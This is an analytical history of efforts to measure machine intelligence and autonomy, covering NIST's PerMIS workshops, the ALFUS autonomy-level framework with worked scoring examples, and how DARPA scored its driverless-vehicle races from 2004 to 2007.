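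Sukhan Lee doubted that anyone could turn Meystel's long list into a measure. He warned that the items might not "represent the engine but the expressions", meaning that they might be signs of intelligence without explaining what produced it. Charles Weisbin of NASA wondered whether such a broad meeting could reach tangible conclusions and asked for about five specific questions. Meystel began his reply with the most basic question, what the vector of intelligence should contain. A. Yavnai recommended measuring autonomy instead of intelligence, because people could more easily agree on what it meant. Participants in later workshops used that idea in a scale for unmanned vehicles.

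The participants also briefly discussed the dangers of intelligent machines. George Bekey, a roboticist, brought up an article by Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems, who feared that such machines would one day reproduce themselves and escape human control. Bekey thought scientists who measured machine intelligence without considering its effects on society were neglecting their responsibilities. Albus called Joy's fears "largely unfounded and overblown" and wanted to concentrate on using intelligent machines to end poverty. Cherniavsky defended Joy for raising the subject and thought the public should take part in the debate. None of the 25 coordinates measured how much harm a machine could do.

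### From theory to robot tests

The second workshop met in Mexico City in 2001, alongside two IEEE control conferences. Messina, Meystel and Reeker (2001) wrote its white paper, *Measuring Performance and Intelligence of Intelligent Systems*, and narrowed the aim considerably. They wanted to measure how well a machine did its declared job under a wider range of conditions than an ordinary machine could handle. They did not want a test of general common sense or a new Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person.

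The new white paper listed 18 abilities to test, including interpreting vague commands, changing a plan halfway through and coping with a failed sensor. In one example, a robot was told to "Go to the window nearest to me" without being given the window's position. In another, a robot had to collect signatures on a document and decide what to do if a manager was away. Abilities like these were far easier to turn into trials than the 25 coordinates. Testers could, for instance, cover one of a robot's cameras and see whether it still finished its task. But the paper also kept the coordinates almost unchanged, merging two and adding one about how the machine combined and divided concepts. The coordinates still had no agreed units or test procedures.

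The meetings continued to mix theory and practice. *Measuring the Performance and Intelligence of Systems* (Messina and Meystel, 2002) includes papers on measuring the position of a moving robot and on how test results for the PackBot, a small tracked robot, compared with experience in the field. It also has a paper on the self and consciousness. Another paper concerns "effective planning horizons", so at least one of the coordinates still interested researchers, though as something to build into a machine's design.

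In *Performance Measures for Intelligent Systems Measures of Technology Readiness*, Albus and Meystel (2003) explained that the first three workshops had outlined a theory and that the fourth, in 2003, would begin to apply measures to practical problems in industry and the armed forces. NIST's *2003 Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems (PerMIS'03) Workshop* invited papers on measures borrowed from other disciplines, including technology readiness levels, which grade a machine's maturity rather than its intelligence.

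Some of Meystel's vocabulary survived the change. Madhavan and Messina, in *Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems (PerMIS) 2006 Workshop*, printed a version of the readiness scale adapted from the 2003 white paper. This version described progress up the scale partly as growth in "resolution". At level 5, for example, developers were supposed to check whether they had divided the machine's possible states properly. The organisers had used ideas meant for grading intelligence to describe the stages of an engineering project.

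By 2006 the workshop was mainly about applications. Its 33 regular papers covered subjects such as vehicle safety, threat evaluation and rescue robots. Madhavan and Messina cited the Army's 646 missions with the Demo III vehicle as a model readiness test. Participants watched emergency workers try out robots at a fire-training academy and bomb squads demonstrate theirs at NIST. These exercises showed developers realistic conditions, but Madhavan and Messina acknowledged that the exercises lacked the statistically significant experiments of a full readiness assessment.

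A half-day session that year dealt with ASSIST, a DARPA programme to develop wearable sensors that would help soldiers remember and report what they had seen. NIST was the independent evaluator. Three research teams described their systems for tracking soldiers and recognising objects and actions, and the evaluators gave five talks on how they had tested both the technology and its usefulness. This was a practical answer to Evans and Messina's question about components and whole systems, since a sensor can recognise objects accurately and still be of little use to a soldier writing a report.

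The practical work also dealt with some problems the 2000 white paper had identified in competitions. Luck could decide a single contest, outdoor courses might not be equally difficult, and artificial ones could be too easy. Judges could not assess a robot's software separately from its body unless all the competitors had the same body. The white paper recommended demanding courses with instruments to record what each robot did. NIST pursued this approach in its rescue-robot tests. Four years after the white paper, DARPA gave every team in LAGR the same robot, though that does not prove that DARPA took the idea from PerMIS.

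### The end of the series

The eleventh workshop, held in College Park, Maryland, from March 20 to 22, 2012, appears to have been the last. dblp's bibliography of the proceedings, *Workshop on Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems (PerMIS)*, has no later entries, and NIST published the final volume that November. The series had already become less regular, with no workshop in 2011.

The 2012 workshop's theme was cyber-physical systems, which combine computers with physical equipment, as in automated factories and electricity grids. According to NIST's *Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems (PerMIS) Workshop* (2012), Jim Overholt, an Army robotics scientist, planned to discuss why battlefield robots made so little use of autonomy and to ask whether advanced autonomy was needed at all. The Army had more than 8,000 robots in Southwest Asia at the peak in 2010, but soldiers still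 operated them mainly by remote control. A buyer of such robots would have learned more from a test of driving by remote control than from a vector of intelligence.

NIST does not appear to have published a reason for ending the series, so any explanation is an inference. The programme shows no sign of a lack of money, though that remains possible. DARPA and the National Science Foundation both contributed funds in 2012, and the Foundation paid for students to attend. NIST also reorganised between 2000 and 2012, moving the Intelligent Systems Division from the Manufacturing Engineering Laboratory to the Engineering Laboratory, but the division was still running the workshop in 2012.

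Albus and Meystel had both died by then, and the 2012 meeting included a session in their memory. They had been the two people most committed to a general theory of machine intelligence. Their deaths alone probably do not explain why the series ended, since the workshops had turned to applications years earlier and Messina and Madhavan were running them.

Competition from other meetings is a more likely cause, though the evidence is circumstantial. In *2009 Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems (PerMIS'09) Workshop*, the organisers still called PerMIS the only workshop of its kind. By the following year, researchers had several other places to discuss robot testing. *The Role of Experiments in Robotics Research* mentions annual workshops on benchmarks at a major robotics conference from 2006 to 2009, two more at another conference, and a new IEEE committee on evaluating robots. Madhavan,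 the PerMIS programme chair, helped organise these efforts. Researchers no longer needed a separate workshop to present a robot test, and those working on rescue robots could take their methods to a standards body.

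## The attempt to grade the autonomy of unmanned systems

By 2003 several American agencies had their own scales for the autonomy of unmanned vehicles, and the same number could mean different things on different scales. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)*, a set of NIST slides by Huang, reproduces several of them. On the Army Science Board's scale, which started with a remote-controlled toy at level 0, a level 5 machine could reason about a complex mission. On a scale for ground vehicles, level 5 meant driving cross-country with frequent human help. Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people supervise machines, had written a ten-level list in which a level 5 computer suggested one action and carried it out if a person approved.

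Military buyers wanted a common scale so that they could specify in a contract how much autonomy they expected, and testers could check whether the system had it. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) reports that the armed forces had struggled for years to find a common way of stating such requirements. They needed a short description for senior decision makers and a detailed one for engineers. The Army's Future Combat Systems programme, for which the Army had tested the Demo III vehicle, needed definitions soonest because it planned the Defense Department's largest family of robots.

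On July 18, 2003, people from more than 20 government organisations met at NIST and founded a working group on Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, or ALFUS. The group chose Future Combat Systems as its first client and began by agreeing on vocabulary (Huang, 2004, *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*). It limited the early meetings to government staff and their contractors to make progress quickly, and later opened them to everyone in the field. By August 2007 it had held 17 workshops, the last alongside that year's PerMIS.

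### Three axes

Most earlier scales graded a machine mainly on how little it depended on people. Huang and colleagues objected that a washing machine needs no help during a wash cycle, yet nobody would call it highly autonomous. They therefore graded machines on three axes: the complexity of the mission, the complexity of the environment, and independence from human help. They first called the combination of all three the machine's "level of autonomy", but later used that name only for independence from human help and renamed the combination "contextual autonomous capability".

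One measure of mission complexity is how many subtasks the mission has and how many layers they divide into. Another is how closely the machine has to collaborate with others, from not at all to sharing an understanding of the mission's purpose. A third is the percentage of the mission the machine can carry out without a plan prepared beforehand.

The main measure of environmental complexity is the solution ratio:

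$$\text{solution ratio} = \frac{\text{choices open to the robot}}{\text{choices that meet the mission's objectives}}$$

In a flat, empty field, every direction is acceptable for a while, so the ratio is 1. If no choice is acceptable, the ratio is infinite. However, the ratio does not capture some kinds of difficulty. A robot on a railway line and one in a tunnel through rubble can both have a ratio of 1, although the tunnel is much harder. Huang and colleagues therefore added a separate grade for how tight the passage is. They suggested calling a bridge "highly restrictive" if it is only 5 percent wider than the robot. They also proposed counting the obstacles in a square kilometre and recording how fast the surroundings change.

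To measure independence from human help, a tester can divide the time operators spend intervening by the length of the mission. The tester can also record how much of the plan people wrote in advance and what kind of orders the operator gives. An operator who only assigns a mission leaves the machine far more to do than one who plots its route or controls its motors directly. Operators' mental workload also counts on this axis, but Huang and colleagues admitted that evaluators might judge it differently.

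### From scores to a level

To grade a machine, a tester first chooses which metrics apply and how much weight to give each. The tester then breaks the mission into tasks, and the tasks into smaller ones, until they are simple enough to score. The tester scores each of the smallest tasks on every chosen metric and averages the results to get a score for that task. These task scores are then averaged to grade the larger task they belong to, and so on up to the whole mission. This gives one score for each axis.

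Huang and colleagues illustrate the method with a mission to reconnoitre a route. One of its subtasks, moving to a standoff position, scores 6 on one metric of mission complexity and 8 on another. The second metric has a weight of 1.2, so the score for the subtask is

$$\frac{6 \times 1 + 8 \times 1.2}{2} = 7.8$$

The published method divides by the number of metrics. Dividing by the sum of the weights, as in an ordinary weighted average, would give 7.1. Under the published method, two perfect scores of 10 would produce 11, which is above the maximum on a ten-point scale. The group had not decided whether the weights should add up to a fixed total.

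Huang's slides compare three ways of combining the metrics of mission complexity, and the project had not settled on averaging them. Adding the scores and rescaling them is simple but can hide a serious weakness, such as very slow reactions, behind good results elsewhere. Taking the lowest score gives a buyer more assurance but could force developers to spend heavily on perfecting every ability. The third method, a compromise, sorts the metrics into four groups (observing, orienting, deciding and acting), adds the scores within each group, and takes the lowest of the four results.

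Most participants thought that a single number for all three axes was too simple, but an appendix to the 2007 framework includes a trial version. Each axis gets 0 to 3 points, and the sum gives a level from 0 to 9, with level 10 reserved for the ideal machine. The appendix lists 3 + 3 + 0 and 2 + 2 + 2 as two ways to reach level 6. Zero points for independence means remote control, so a robot that a person steers throughout a hard mission on difficult ground could reach level 6. Adding the points therefore allows a remote-controlled robot to score too high, a problem the three axes were meant to prevent with washing machines.

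### An illustrative calculation

The following example uses invented scores. A robot carries a sensor to a given point, once along an open road and once through rubble. Each trip takes 40 minutes. On the road, 10 of the 12 directions the robot considers at a typical moment are acceptable, for a solution ratio of 1.2. In the rubble, only two of the 12 are acceptable, for a ratio of 6. The framework has no rule for converting these ratios into points, so the example assigns 1 point to the road and 8 to the rubble. The operator intervenes for 4 minutes on the road (10 percent of the trip) and 20 minutes in the rubble (50 percent). All weights are 1.

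| | Open road | Rubble |
|---|---|---|
| Number of subtasks | 3 | 3 |
| Planning during the mission | 5 | 5 |
| **Mission complexity** | **4** | **4** |
| Solution ratio | 1 | 8 |
| Density of obstacles | 1 | 6 |
| **Environmental complexity** | **1** | **7** |
| Time without intervention | 8 | 5 |
| Kind of orders needed | 8 | 3 |
| **Independence from human help** | **8** | **4** |
| **Average of the three axes** | **4.3** | **5.0** |

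The robot scores higher overall in rubble than on a road, even though it needed five times as much help there. That makes some sense if the score is meant to reward work in difficult places. But a buyer who took it as a measure of independence would wrongly conclude that the robot needed less supervision in rubble. The three separate scores show the trade-off clearly.

Now suppose that robots A and B search the same rubble. A has the more complex mission but needs more help.

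| | Mission | Environment | Independence | Average, equal weights | Average, independence counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 8 | 7 | 3 | 6.0 | 5.25 |
| Robot B | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5.7 | 5.75 |

With equal weights A wins, and with a double weight on independence B wins. A is 4 points ahead on mission complexity and B is 3 points ahead on independence, so if the weights of those axes are $w_M$ and $w_H$, A ranks higher only when

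$$4w_M > 3w_H$$

B therefore overtakes A once independence has more than 4/3 the weight of mission complexity. Taking the lowest score instead of the average also puts B ahead, by 4 to 3. The framework allows both methods, so an official who preferred one of the robots could choose the method that favoured it.

### Weights, overlaps and effort

Huang and colleagues left the problem of weights open. They expected each programme to set its own weights according to its priorities, and recommended using only 0 or 1 until they had written guidelines. This rules out fine adjustments, but a tester can still change the result by giving an inconvenient metric a weight of 0. A buyer could prevent that by fixing the metrics and weights before testing began, as NIST did with its scoring rules for speech recognition.

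The axes also overlap. Rubble makes an environment complex, but it also forces a robot to revise its plans, which can raise the score for mission complexity, so the same rubble can count twice. In the example, raising the planning score in rubble from 5 to 9 for this reason would raise the overall average from 5.0 to 5.7. The working group considered merging the mission and environment axes, but most participants preferred to keep three so that people would consider each aspect. They left the rules for separating the axes to later workshops.

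Difficulty depends on the robot as well as the place. A large vehicle can cross a ditch that stops a small one, but may be too wide for a bridge that the small one can use. Participants also wondered whether an ant and a robot that both work without human help have the same level of autonomy. Huang and colleagues leaned towards comparing machines only within a stated context, such as ground vehicles off road. This is reasonable for a buyer choosing between similar vehicles, but it gives up much of the common scale that the agencies had wanted. Even within one context, questions about scoring remained open. One, according to notes published by NIST, was whether a vehicle's level would change if it drove through the same surroundings at a different speed.

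Scoring every subtask would also take a lot of work. With the 2007 framework's roughly 17 metrics, a mission with 50 of the smallest tasks, tested in 10 environments, would require about 8,500 scores, and most robots have more than one mission. Huang and colleagues conceded that covering every mission in every environment would take "an enormous amount of effort". They suggested scoring only the first layer of tasks, or limiting every mission to three layers: the group, the vehicle and its basic skills. They also designed a spreadsheet to do the arithmetic, but stopped concentrating on it until the group agreed on the metrics. The spreadsheet could not have saved much effort, since people would still have had to judge the scores.

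*Autonomy levels*, an online teaching text on robotics, identifies some of the same gaps, including the lack of common scoring scales and of a standard way to divide up a mission. It warns that without these, subjective judgements will affect comparisons between competing companies. This is a serious weakness for government buyers, who would often use the scale to compare competitors' products.

### Predicting what a machine will do

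An ALFUS score describes a machine on particular missions in particular places, but a buyer usually wants to know how it will do on a mission it has not attempted. The score also mixes what the machine did with how hard the job was. Huang and colleagues let whoever wrote the mission's goals specify how well the machine had to perform.

In *Development of a non-contextual model for determining the autonomy level* (2013), Durst, Gray and Trentini tried to measure a machine's potential instead. Before the machine went into the field, they tested its components separately and combined the results into one number, the non-contextual autonomy potential. A robot that operates without human help gets the same autonomy level whether it completes its mission or fails completely. Separating autonomy from success is useful because an operator may need to know that a robot will act alone, even if it acts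 badly. But the number leaves out the mission and the environment, which ALFUS had added to deal with the washing machine.

A year later, Durst, Gray and colleagues (2014) made the mission part of the assessment again in *A Framework for Predicting the Mission-Specific Performance of Autonomous Unmanned Systems*. They predicted a machine's "mission performance potential", meaning how well it can do on a given mission at a given level of autonomy. They did not assume that more autonomy improves performance, so the method allows for a drone that tracks a target better with an operator's help. A buyer could use the predictions to choose between two drones for one job, or to decide how much control to leave with the operator.

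Durst and colleagues calculated the score for a drone tracking a target and compared it with field tests of the same drone. This was a better check than ALFUS had received because the tests could have shown the prediction to be wrong. But one drone on one kind of mission is weak evidence for a method meant to compare many machines. Durst and colleagues also wrote, 11 years after the ALFUS group first met, that the field had not yet validated and adopted any definitive measure of autonomy.

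### What became of ALFUS

NIST published the group's vocabulary in 2004 and its framework in December 2007. The participants had decided in April 2007 to publish the framework while they continued to work on it. It still had no scale for scoring the solution ratio, and the group had not worked out how much a small change in the data would alter a machine's score. The group's first client used a simpler system. The lead contractor for Future Combat Systems defined five levels by how much people did: remote control, teleoperation, human directed, human aided and autonomous. Huang and colleagues considered these levels consistent with their framework, but using them did not require adding up scores.

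In January 2008 the group joined SAE, an engineering standards organisation best known for its work on cars and aircraft, and became its committee on performance measures for unmanned systems. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, 2008) revised the vocabulary that October. The vocabulary later became the basis of a standard, SAE International's *Unmanned Systems Terminology Based on the ALFUS Framework*, first published in 2013. SAE reaffirmed the standard in 2019 and stabilised it in June 2025, meaning that it no longer expects to revise it regularly. The standard covers terms and definitions, which engineers could agree on without agreeing on how many points something like teleoperation was worth. The vocabulary was therefore the part of ALFUS that lasted longest.

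In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed many of the studies that the Defense Department had funded and recommended that the department "abandon the debate over definitions of levels of autonomy". The task force argued that a machine does not have one level for a whole mission. A drone may follow its route automatically while a person operates its camera, and so be at two levels at once. Developers who treated the levels as a roadmap also tended to add functions to the machine without considering how people would work with it. The resulting systems coped poorly with surprises, and the armed forces had to assign extra staff to fill the gaps. A commentator in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, rejected levels for the simpler reason that different authors' levels "rarely agree".

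The task force mainly blamed popular misreadings of Sheridan's list and did not name ALFUS in this part of its argument. Some of the criticism does not apply to ALFUS, which scores each subtask separately and can show that a machine needs help with one part of a mission but not another. The criticism does apply to ALFUS's summary scale from 0 to 10. Huang and colleagues had acknowledged that a machine's level could change during a mission but had not decided how to represent the changes.

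The task force proposed replacing levels with three ways of examining a design. Designers would ask what the software does for each kind of user, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander, and how the division of work changes between take-off, the main part of the mission and landing. They would also look for five trade-offs, such as the one between working very well in expected conditions and adapting to unexpected ones. The task force gave the example of a drone operation planned for 20 continuous patrols. Commanders later demanded 85, and it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single patrol.

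These are good questions for a designer, but the answers do not produce a score. A buyer comparing two robots would still have needed a test, and the task force separately urged the Pentagon to develop new ways of testing autonomous systems. Its framework reached the officials who planned the research. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing to industry, presented it as part of the background to the department's programme.

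### The driving levels

SAE's levels of driving automation spread much further than ALFUS, probably because they are much narrower. They classify only how a driver and an automated feature divide the work of driving. At level 0 the driver does all of it, and at level 1 the feature either steers or controls the speed. At level 2 it does both, but the driver must keep watching the road. A level 3 feature does all the driving in certain conditions and can ask the driver to take over. A level 4 feature needs nobody to take over as long as it stays within its intended conditions, and a level 5 feature has no such limits. Assigning a level does not require choosing weights or scoring subtasks, and lawmakers can attach different rules to each level. *Autonomy levels* describes a similar six-level scale for drones by Drone Industry Insights. But a car's level does not measure its ability. A level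 4 shuttle that can use only one quiet street ranks above a level 2 system that handles thousands of miles of motorway, and a buyer cannot tell from the level how safely either drives.

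## How DARPA scored its driverless vehicle races, 2004–2007

DARPA offered a cash prize to the team whose driverless vehicle crossed a desert fastest. This was much simpler than the scoring at NIST, where engineers were then debating how many points a robot should get for crossing rubble.

Congress had authorised DARPA to award up to $10 million a year in prizes for research with military uses. Any competition that paid out more than $1 million needed approval from a senior Pentagon official. Congress had also set a goal for a third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, so DARPA used its new authority for driverless vehicles.

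### Why DARPA chose a race

A prize lets an agency open a contest widely and pay only for success, whereas a contract requires it to choose a team in advance and usually to pay even if the vehicle fails. In a report to Congress, DARPA (2006) explained that a race would attract people from outside the autonomous vehicle community and let officials compare many technologies directly. DARPA also wanted complete vehicles that drove reliably at 15 to 20 miles per hour, which research on separate components could not guarantee.

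Stine (2009), in *Federally Funded Innovation Inducement Prizes*, a review for members of Congress, noted concerns that competitors would share less information and duplicate one another's work. The prize was also only part of the cost. DARPA spent about $7.8 million on running the 2005 race, nearly four times the $2 million prize, and the teams paid for their own vehicles.

### The 2004 race

The April 2003 version of DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules* offered $1 million to the fastest vehicle to finish within ten hours, and nothing to anyone else. Team members could not touch their vehicle on the route or send it any signals. The vehicle had to carry all its computers. The only outside signals it could use were DARPA's stop commands and navigation signals open to every team, such as GPS.

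Each vehicle carried an emergency stop that officials controlled by radio to keep people safe. One setting halted the vehicle but left its computers running so it could continue later, and the other shut it down completely. If officials halted a vehicle through no fault of its own, for instance because a broken-down rival was blocking a narrow road, they deducted the waiting time from its total. If they had to stop it from driving off a bridge or out of bounds, they disqualified the team, so teams could not rely on officials to correct a vehicle's driving.

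On March 13, 2004, DARPA had 15 vehicles ready to start near Barstow, California. Two teams withdrew at the last moment, leaving 13 vehicles to attempt the 142-mile course, according to Scientific American. None finished. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm went farthest, covering 7.32 miles before it took a hairpin bend too fast. Another vehicle hit a fence, and Team DAD's pickup truck got stuck on a rock the size of a football.

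The course was difficult from early on. According to AFCEA's *Racing Toward Robotics*, the first three miles had seven turns, and the road became narrow and steep at the fifth. Officials had considered starting with a straight stretch of 20 to 30 miles, on which the same vehicles would probably have gone much farther. The best distance therefore depended on the order of the obstacles as well as the quality of the vehicles.

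DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, said in Route Fifty's *Online Extra* (2004), "It didn't matter to us if anybody completed the course." He wanted the race to interest people in the field, and it did, drawing 106 applications. But if any result would have satisfied DARPA, the race was better as a way to recruit people than as a test. DARPA doubled the prize and scheduled another race.

### Choosing the 2005 field

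DARPA received 195 applications for the second race but had room for only 25 vehicles on the route. At least two of DARPA's technical staff scored each of the 136 videos that teams sent in. In May 2005, pairs of officials visited 118 teams and watched each vehicle make three runs on a standard course of about 200 metres, with turns and obstacles. They also judged how well each team managed its people and its testing. After a second round of visits in August, 43 teams went on to an eight-day qualifying event at the California Speedway.

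The qualifying course was about 2.5 miles long and included a narrow gate, a steep hill and a 100-foot tunnel that blocked GPS signals. Officials judged the vehicles on time, obstacles avoided and gates passed, but DARPA did not disclose how much each counted. *DARPA Grand Challenge (2005)*, an encyclopedia article, infers from the results that gates mattered most. Withholding the weights made the score harder to game but prevented rejected teams from checking the decision.

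Twenty-three vehicles finished at least one qualifying run, and five of them finished all of theirs. DARPA chose 23 teams for the desert race. It later reported that performance at each stage had correlated with performance in the race, and took this as proof that its methods were valid, though the proof is incomplete because the rejected vehicles never raced. There were also exceptions, such as Mojavaton, which completed the qualifying course on its first attempt but covered only 23 miles in the desert.

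### The five finishers

The race took place on October 8, 2005, over 132 miles of desert around Primm, Nevada. DARPA had barred teams from the area since late July.

| Team | Vehicle | Average speed (mph) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Stanley | 19.1 | 6 h 53 min |
| Carnegie Mellon, Red Team | Sandstorm | 18.6 | about 7 h 5 min |
| Carnegie Mellon, Red Team Too | H1ghlander | 18.2 | about 7 h 15 min |
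| Gray Team | Kat-5 | 17.5 | about 7 h 30 min |
| Oshkosh Truck | TerraMax | 10.2 | about 12 h 55 min |

TerraMax, a very large truck, had covered about 80 miles when officials stopped it at sunset to protect the crew following it. They thought it could still finish within the limit of ten hours' driving, so they let it wait overnight with its engine running and continue at sunrise. It completed the course, as four other vehicles did, but it was about three hours over the limit and therefore ineligible for the prize. DARPA called this the first time a ground vehicle had operated autonomously for more than 24 hours without human intervention, apart from commands to stop and resume and five gallons of fuel, although TerraMax was parked for roughly half of that time.

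### What the clock and the route file left out

Scoring by elapsed time rewarded both speed and reliability. A vehicle could not win if it drove well for 81 miles and then failed, as one did, or if it averaged less than the 13.2 miles per hour needed to finish within the ten-hour limit. But narrowly missing a utility pole did not count against a vehicle.

Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a file that listed points along the route, the width of the permitted corridor and the speed limit on each stretch, so a vehicle did not have to work out where to go. In its 2003 rules, DARPA had written that future combat vehicles would operate "without the benefit of road signs, pre-programmed routes, etc.", but the race tested only a vehicle's ability to stay on a road that could be narrower than the error in its GPS position and to avoid obstacles that the file did not show.

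The rules banned human control during the race, but people could help plan the route in the two hours before it. Urmson (2004) reports that Carnegie Mellon's team mapped about 50,000 square miles around the race corridor for the 2004 race, then used software and a group of human experts to plan a safe route.

The speed limits also narrowed the range of finishing times. At the permitted speeds, the 2005 course took about six hours, so even a perfect vehicle could have beaten Stanley by only about 53 minutes. The first four vehicles finished within about 40 minutes of one another. The race was much better at identifying which vehicles could finish than at ranking those that did.

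### Traffic rules in the Urban Challenge

DARPA's third race, the Urban Challenge, took place on November 3, 2007, on the streets of a former air base in Victorville, California. Vehicles shared the roads with one another and 30 cars driven by professionals. DARPA's original authority to award cash prizes had lapsed, and according to New Atlas, it planned to award only trophies until a Pentagon official approved cash. The prizes were $2 million, $1 million and $500,000. Unlike in the earlier races, DARPA also gave 11 of the 89 applicants contracts worth up to $1 million each.

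Thirty-five teams reached the qualifying event, which had separate courses for merging into traffic, staying in lane and parking, and taking turns at four-way stops. Failing a test did not always eliminate a team. Stanford Racing Team's *Race Log* records that its car, Junior, failed the merging test because a software bug made it wait too long before some left turns. Junior was allowed another try, and Tether declared the test a success after the car completed three clean laps in just over three minutes. The second chance was probably justified, since Junior finished second in the race, but it shows that selection still depended on an official's judgement.

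DARPA gave the 11 finalists a map of the roads a day or two before the race. DARPA recalls that each team received a mission file, which listed the checkpoints its car had to visit in order, only five minutes before the car set off. Each car therefore had to choose its own route, which the desert vehicles had not needed to do. Each car had three missions, designed to total 60 miles. The missions differed from team to team, so the cars did not face exactly the same test.

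Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) describes 150 DARPA officials judging the cars with the help of the California Driver Handbook. The criteria that Nuit Blanche's *Small summary of what DARPA's Urban Challenge entails* (2007) reproduces include staying in lane, halting at stop lines, keeping a minimum following distance and avoiding excessive delay. Officials were to convert errors into extra time. In outline, a car's score was

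$$T = t_{\text{finish}} - t_{\text{start}} - t_{\text{pauses}} + \sum_k p_k$$

where $t_{\text{pauses}}$ is the time officials credited for halting the car and $p_k$ is the penalty for its $k$th error. The lowest total won. The size of the penalties was a judgement about how much time good driving was worth. If two cars were 15 minutes apart and the faster one ran a stop sign, a 10-minute penalty would leave it ahead, but a 20-minute penalty would put it behind.

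The penalties may not have affected the final ranking. DARPA says that its officials analysed infractions and run times overnight. Jalopnik's *DARPA Grand Challenge*, correcting its own earlier criticism of MIT, reported that no team was penalised for a traffic infraction and that finishing times decided the result. Both accounts can be true if the officials reviewed the errors and chose not to penalise them. The driving rules still mattered because officials could remove a car from the course. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007* reports that they removed two during the first mission for going too slowly and holding up traffic.

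Six cars finished. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won, followed by Stanford's Junior and Virginia Tech's Odin. MIT was fourth, and Cornell and the Ben Franklin Racing Team from Philadelphia also finished. Only the Philadelphia team did so without a DARPA development contract, according to Lockheed Martin's *Philadelphia Based Autonomous Car Finishes DARPA's International Urban Challenge Competition* (2007) and DARPA's spending records. The contracts may not explain why the other five finished, since DARPA had chosen those teams for their promise.

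The result was harder to follow than those of the desert races. According to DARPA's archived account, Junior crossed the finish line a minute before Boss, and Stanford's log also shows Junior finishing first. DARPA's current website has Boss crossing first and Junior following 19 minutes later. The website's order is probably based on adjusted times rather than on which car crossed the line first. Stanford understood that Boss had averaged about a mile an hour more than Junior's 13.7, a difference of about 17 minutes over Junior's 56 miles.

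### The collision between MIT and Cornell

About four and a half hours into the race, Cornell's Skynet was turning at a junction when its software registered an obstacle that wasn't there. It braked, reversed towards the stop line and then moved forward again. MIT's Talos had come up behind it, and the two cars collided. In *The MIT – Cornell Collision and Why It Happened*, a joint study by the two teams, Fletcher, Teller and colleagues traced the collision to faults in both cars.

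A bug in Talos's map had made its lane about 3 metres too wide, so Talos drove past the official car following Skynet instead of queuing behind it, then pulled alongside Skynet and cut in front. Talos's software classified objects as moving or stationary and could misclassify a slow car as stationary. Skynet's software ignored Talos because Talos was outside the lane edge Skynet had calculated. The cars touched at low speed and were only scraped. Officials separated them, and both finished the race.

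Fletcher and colleagues list seven collisions or near misses between the driverless cars. MIT's car, Talos, was involved in five, though the list relies partly on MIT's data and may be more complete for MIT than for other teams. Officials also prevented some accidents, in one case by halting the Philadelphia team's car just before it could merge into a stationary rival. They halted Stanford's car, Junior, 11 times for 78 minutes in total, never at Stanford's request. The race is good evidence that six cars could complete their missions with people watching and ready to stop them, but weaker evidence that they could have shared a street safely without those people.

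### One run per vehicle

Each vehicle raced only once in each event, so luck had a large effect. A simple model shows how large. If a vehicle fails on average once every $m$ miles, and is equally likely to fail anywhere, its chance of completing a course of $L$ miles is

$$P = e^{-L/m}$$

In 2005, the 23 vehicles covered a total of 1,112 miles and 18 failed, an average of one failure every 62 miles. If all 23 had been equally reliable, each would have had a 12 percent chance of completing the 132-mile course. Two or three would probably have finished, and there was about one chance in eight that five or more would. The list of finishers alone therefore doesn't prove that those five were more reliable than the rest, though their qualifying results and the fact that both Carnegie Mellon vehicles finished make it more likely. LAGR's repeated runs on unfamiliar courses were a much better way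 to separate skill from luck.

Hardware also affected the result of the 2005 race, although DARPA and Stanford both described it as largely a software competition because ordinary off-road vehicles could handle the terrain. H1ghlander was doing very well until its engine began to lose power. Twelve years later, according to Robohub's *DARPA challenge mystery solved and how to handle Robocar failures* (2017), people discovered that pressing on a small electronic controller made the engine falter. An earlier rollover may have damaged the part. H1ghlander finished only about 20 minutes behind Stanley, so the fault may have determined who won the $2 million prize.

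DARPA kept the course secret, which was the races' greatest strength as a measurement. Teams couldn't rehearse the route, and by 2007 they had only minutes to see their missions. DARPA also ran the event itself, so builders couldn't arrange favourable conditions for their own vehicles, as Martin Marietta's engineers had done for the Autonomous Land Vehicle.

Comparisons between years are less reliable because DARPA changed the route, and the 2005 course began on a dry lake bed. DARPA emphasised that the best vehicles had gone from completing 5 percent of the route to all of it in 19 months, but the typical vehicle improved less. Half of the 2005 field covered 26 miles or less, under a fifth of the course. The improvement was still real, because the same vehicle, Sandstorm, went from 7 miles in 2004 to 132 in 2005.

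### What DARPA told Congress

In its 2006 report to Congress, DARPA argued that the race had changed opinions about what driverless vehicles could do. It wrote that the finishers had shown "conclusively" that such vehicles could cross rugged terrain at useful distances and speeds. A few successes are enough to show that something is possible, but they don't show how often a driverless supply truck would arrive, which an army would need to know before depending on one. DARPA acknowledged that driving safely in all environments, especially near people in cities, remained unsolved.

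The report also listed practical benefits. Oshkosh had fitted technology from TerraMax to an Army cargo truck and demonstrated it in January 2006. Team DAD had built a rotating scanner with 64 lasers and was looking for military customers. The scanner was one of the race's clearest technical successes, since by 2007 MIT's car was using a 64-laser scanner from Velodyne, the company run by Team DAD's founders. DARPA had also received proposals from people who had never worked with it, and applicants to engineering schools were mentioning the race.

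DARPA considered press coverage an essential part of the programme's impact and credited the competition for the teams' rapid progress. It had an interest in making that claim because its authority to award prizes was due to expire in 2007. It did not estimate what the same money would have achieved through contracts, so its report is better evidence that the race attracted people than that a prize was the most efficient way to fund the technology.

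### Europe's trials without a prize

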